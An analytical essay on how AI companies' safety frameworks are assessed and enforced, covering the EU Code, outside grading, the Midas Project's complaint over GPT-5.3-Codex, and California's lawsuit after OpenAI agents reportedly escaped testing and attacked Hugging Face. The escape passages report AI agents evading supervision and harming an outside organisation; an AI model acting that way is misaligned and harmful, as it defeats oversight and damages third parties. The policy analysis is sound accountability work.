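1. **Adequacy.** The company considers whether its processes suit the risks of its models, both as it develops and uses them now and as it expects to over the next 12 months.
2. **Adherence.** The company lists any instances since the last assessment in which it did not follow the framework, with the reasons, and any measures it needs to keep following it. If these point to a risk of future breaches, it has to plan how to remedy them.

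OpenAI signed the Code, and its model's break-in at Hugging Face looks like a clear reason for an early assessment. OpenAI had not been running its monitoring on that model. If its framework required the monitoring, the company had to record non-adherence, and if not, it had to consider whether the framework was adequate. A signatory therefore can't clear itself just by showing that a vague framework didn't forbid what it did. Anthropic's yearly procedural review does not cover whether its framework is adequate.

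The main weakness is that the company assesses itself, and Measure 1.3 does not require an outsider to take part. Signatories must give the AI Office their unredacted framework and each update within five business days of confirming it, but that rule does not mention the assessment.

Commitment 10 of the Code partly fills the gap. Signatories have to keep track of their processes, measures and key decisions in managing systemic risk, so that they can show the AI Office on request that they have followed the Code. An official could ask for the record of a decision to run a test without monitoring, but would first have to know, or guess, that somebody had made one.

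A company also has little reason to list its own breaches candidly when the regulator reading the list might fine it. American aviation regulators faced a similar problem with pilots, and they generally waive penalties for pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations to a confidential system. The Code has no comparable protection for a company that records its breaches honestly.

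### Grades from outside

Several groups grade the companies without waiting for an official assessment. The best known is the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, which publishes the *AI Safety Index*. For the December 2025 edition, eight experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ overall, and Google DeepMind received a C. The other five, including Meta and xAI, received a D or D-.

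One of the six areas, governance and accountability, covers whether a company has published its whistleblowing policy, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who spoke up. The panel therefore grades some conduct as well as documents. But its evidence comes from public sources and companies' answers to a questionnaire, so a company whose mistreated employees stayed silent could score better than one whose employees went to the press.

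Stelling and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded only the text of twelve published frameworks. They used 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries, including a group on governance. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would have scored 52 percent.

These scores help show what the frameworks leave out, but a company's score, whether 8 percent or 52 percent, doesn't show how many of its promises it kept. Both sets of grades also predate Anthropic's rewrite in February 2026 and the break-ins that summer.

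Properly grading a company's conduct would require access to its records. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposed seven criteria, including whether a company is likely to comply with its framework and whether the people who implement it have enough power and resources. The paper suggested applying the criteria through surveys, structured rounds of expert judgement, and audits. Of the three, only an audit would normally provide access to the company's records.

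### Promises withdrawn, and promises broken

The broadest accusation comes from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which writes in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that all three leading developers have gone back on their safety promises or found ways around them in the past two years. ARI does not list the cases there, but there are plausible examples for each developer.

Most of the cases involving Anthropic are promises it withdrew. The best known is its commitment to pause, which it dropped in February 2026. It had also committed to define the tests for each safety level by the time it reached the level below, but dropped this less than two months before it first applied its ASL-3 safeguards in 2025. It explained that dangerous capabilities do not fall neatly into levels, and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

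A company that openly withdraws a promise through its policy's amendment procedure does not breach the policy, though it can still let down people who relied on the promise. ARI's case for standards that companies can't rewrite is based on such withdrawals at least as much as on breaches.

Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but published the model's safety information only weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians said the delay broke the commitments Google had made in Seoul. Google replied that it was fulfilling them.

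### The first allegation under SB 53

In February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had rated High for cybersecurity. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards its framework required. Those safeguards were meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

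OpenAI said it had complied with the law. It read its framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model.

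Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objected that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks on its own. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and was relying on substitute tests.

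OpenAI's reading makes some sense as policy, because deception and sabotage are more dangerous in a model that can work alone for a long time. But a company should settle an ambiguity in a safety rule before a release depends on it. If it waits until it writes the release documents, it already knows which interpretation it needs. OpenAI's exemption also depended on a property that the company could not measure well.

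The alleged breach concerned a model-level duty, and the Midas Project could identify it within days by comparing two published documents. OpenAI's defence was much harder to check because it relied partly on the judgement of internal experts, including the company's Safety Advisory Group. An outsider would need the group's records to know whether it had examined the evidence seriously or simply agreed with a planned release.

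The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no penalty over the release has become public. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the possible violation especially embarrassing because the law requires so little. A company picks its own plan and may change it, but it must follow the plan and be honest about it.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

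California acted more forcefully after the Hugging Face break-in. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company on 16 November.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is mainly about how OpenAI ran its research. It alleges that hundreds of agents took part in an attack lasting about two and a half days, and that OpenAI had ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped their test environment. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. The state alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" while assuring the public that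 it tested its models under close supervision.

If the state proves this, OpenAI will have broken company-wide duties. Monitoring of tests protects people only if the company runs it reliably across its research and someone notices when it is off.

The lawsuit's caption cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* relays Politico's report that the break-in fell outside SB 53's rules on disclosure and enforcement. Most of the incidents that SB 53 recognises involve death, injury or enormous damage, none of which Hugging Face suffered. SB 53 also penalises a company for breaking its published framework, but the internal policies on running a test may be in documents that the company never had to publish.

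The older laws let the state argue that OpenAI misled people about its practices, no matter which document described them. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 per violation from each defendant, along with restitution and an order to stop the conduct. That penalty looks small beside SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation, but a court could count many violations under the older law if it treated each misled customer as a separate one.

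OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. It also said the lawsuit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. The problem may be that widespread, since Anthropic has reported similar incidents, but that does not address the allegation that OpenAI broke its own policies and misdescribed its supervision. No court has yet ruled on that allegation.

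The investigation also shows how hard it is to get evidence from inside a company. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a figure that no outside test could have produced. But the state alleges that OpenAI otherwise answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office and will continue to do so.

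Even full records would be useful only to officials who could interpret them. After SB 53 became law, Hirst and Hossain reported in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that Bonta's office had planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists".

### Which kind of breach comes to light

| Case | Kind of duty | How it became known | The company's answer |
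|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's four testing lapses, disclosed in 2024 | Model-level | Anthropic disclosed them | They posed minimal risk |
| Google's late safety information on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | Model-level | Outsiders noticed that it was missing | It was meeting its commitments |
| Missing safeguards for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Model-level | Outsiders compared published documents | The framework did not require them |
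| Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers off for contractors until April 2026 (not necessarily a breach) | Company-wide, since the gap was in one group's access | Anthropic disclosed it in a Risk Report | It corrected its risk rating |
| OpenAI's supervision of its tests, 2026 | Company-wide | The victim alerted OpenAI, and the state investigated | It has strengthened its safeguards, and the problem is industry-wide |

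Outsiders identified two of the three model-level cases from what the companies had or had not published. The company-wide cases came to light because a company disclosed a failure or because one had already harmed an outside organisation. Five cases are too few to prove a pattern, but this is what one would expect if company-wide breaches are harder to see. None of the five concerns a board that never received its quarterly report or an officer who approved a release without reading the evidence. Because such breaches may be hard to see, the lack of allegations is only weak evidence that they don't happen.

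### Whether process duties change decisions

A company could also keep every procedural promise and still make the same decisions it would have made without them. Other industries have had more time to learn how often this happens.

Evidence from the chemical industry is discouraging. After the 1984 Bhopal disaster, American manufacturers set up Responsible Care, a programme of shared principles and management practices. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that members improved their environmental performance more slowly than non-members. The programme had no effective penalties for members who ignored it, so a company could join for the sake of its reputation and change little.

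Evidence from banks is more hopeful, and it directly concerns the responsible officer. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) built an index of how strong and independent the risk function was at large American banks. They took part of it from public filings, such as how the chief risk officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. Banks that scored higher before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans and a lower risk of extreme losses during it. This suggests that an officer's standing matters more than the existence of the post, and that outsiders can partly see that standing. It doesn't prove that the officers caused the difference, because a cautious bank may be more likely to appoint a powerful risk officer.

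The best evidence on audits is an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, randomly selected some plants to have auditors who were assigned at random and paid from a central fund. A second team rechecked some of the readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants then polluted less.

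Anthropic's yearly procedural review resembles the old system in Gujarat, since the company picks the reviewer and presumably pays. The reviewers may still be honest, and a respected one has a reputation to protect, but letting the trust veto the choice, as it can for Risk Reports, would be an easy improvement. Gujarat's rechecking would be harder to copy, because a second reviewer of a board's deliberations would mostly read the same minutes, whereas a second team can measure the smoke from a chimney again.

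Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American plants that had promised to police their own compliance with air pollution law. Plants were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and less likely to if they had poor compliance records. This suggests that a company's internal procedures and a regulator's inspections work better together, and that self-policing is least reliable at companies with poor compliance records.

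Evidence from AI companies is much more limited. OpenAI's delay of Astra shows that a framework can change a decision, but a capability threshold caused that delay, not an officer's veto or a board vote. METR's review of Anthropic's first Risk Report corrected a mistake in the evidence but did not change the conclusion. Companies could provide better evidence by publishing how often their officer or advisory group has refused, delayed or required changes to a release. Reviewers could use a count of zero over several years to decide where to look first, but it would not prove that the process had no effect, since executives may drop risky plans before asking for approval.
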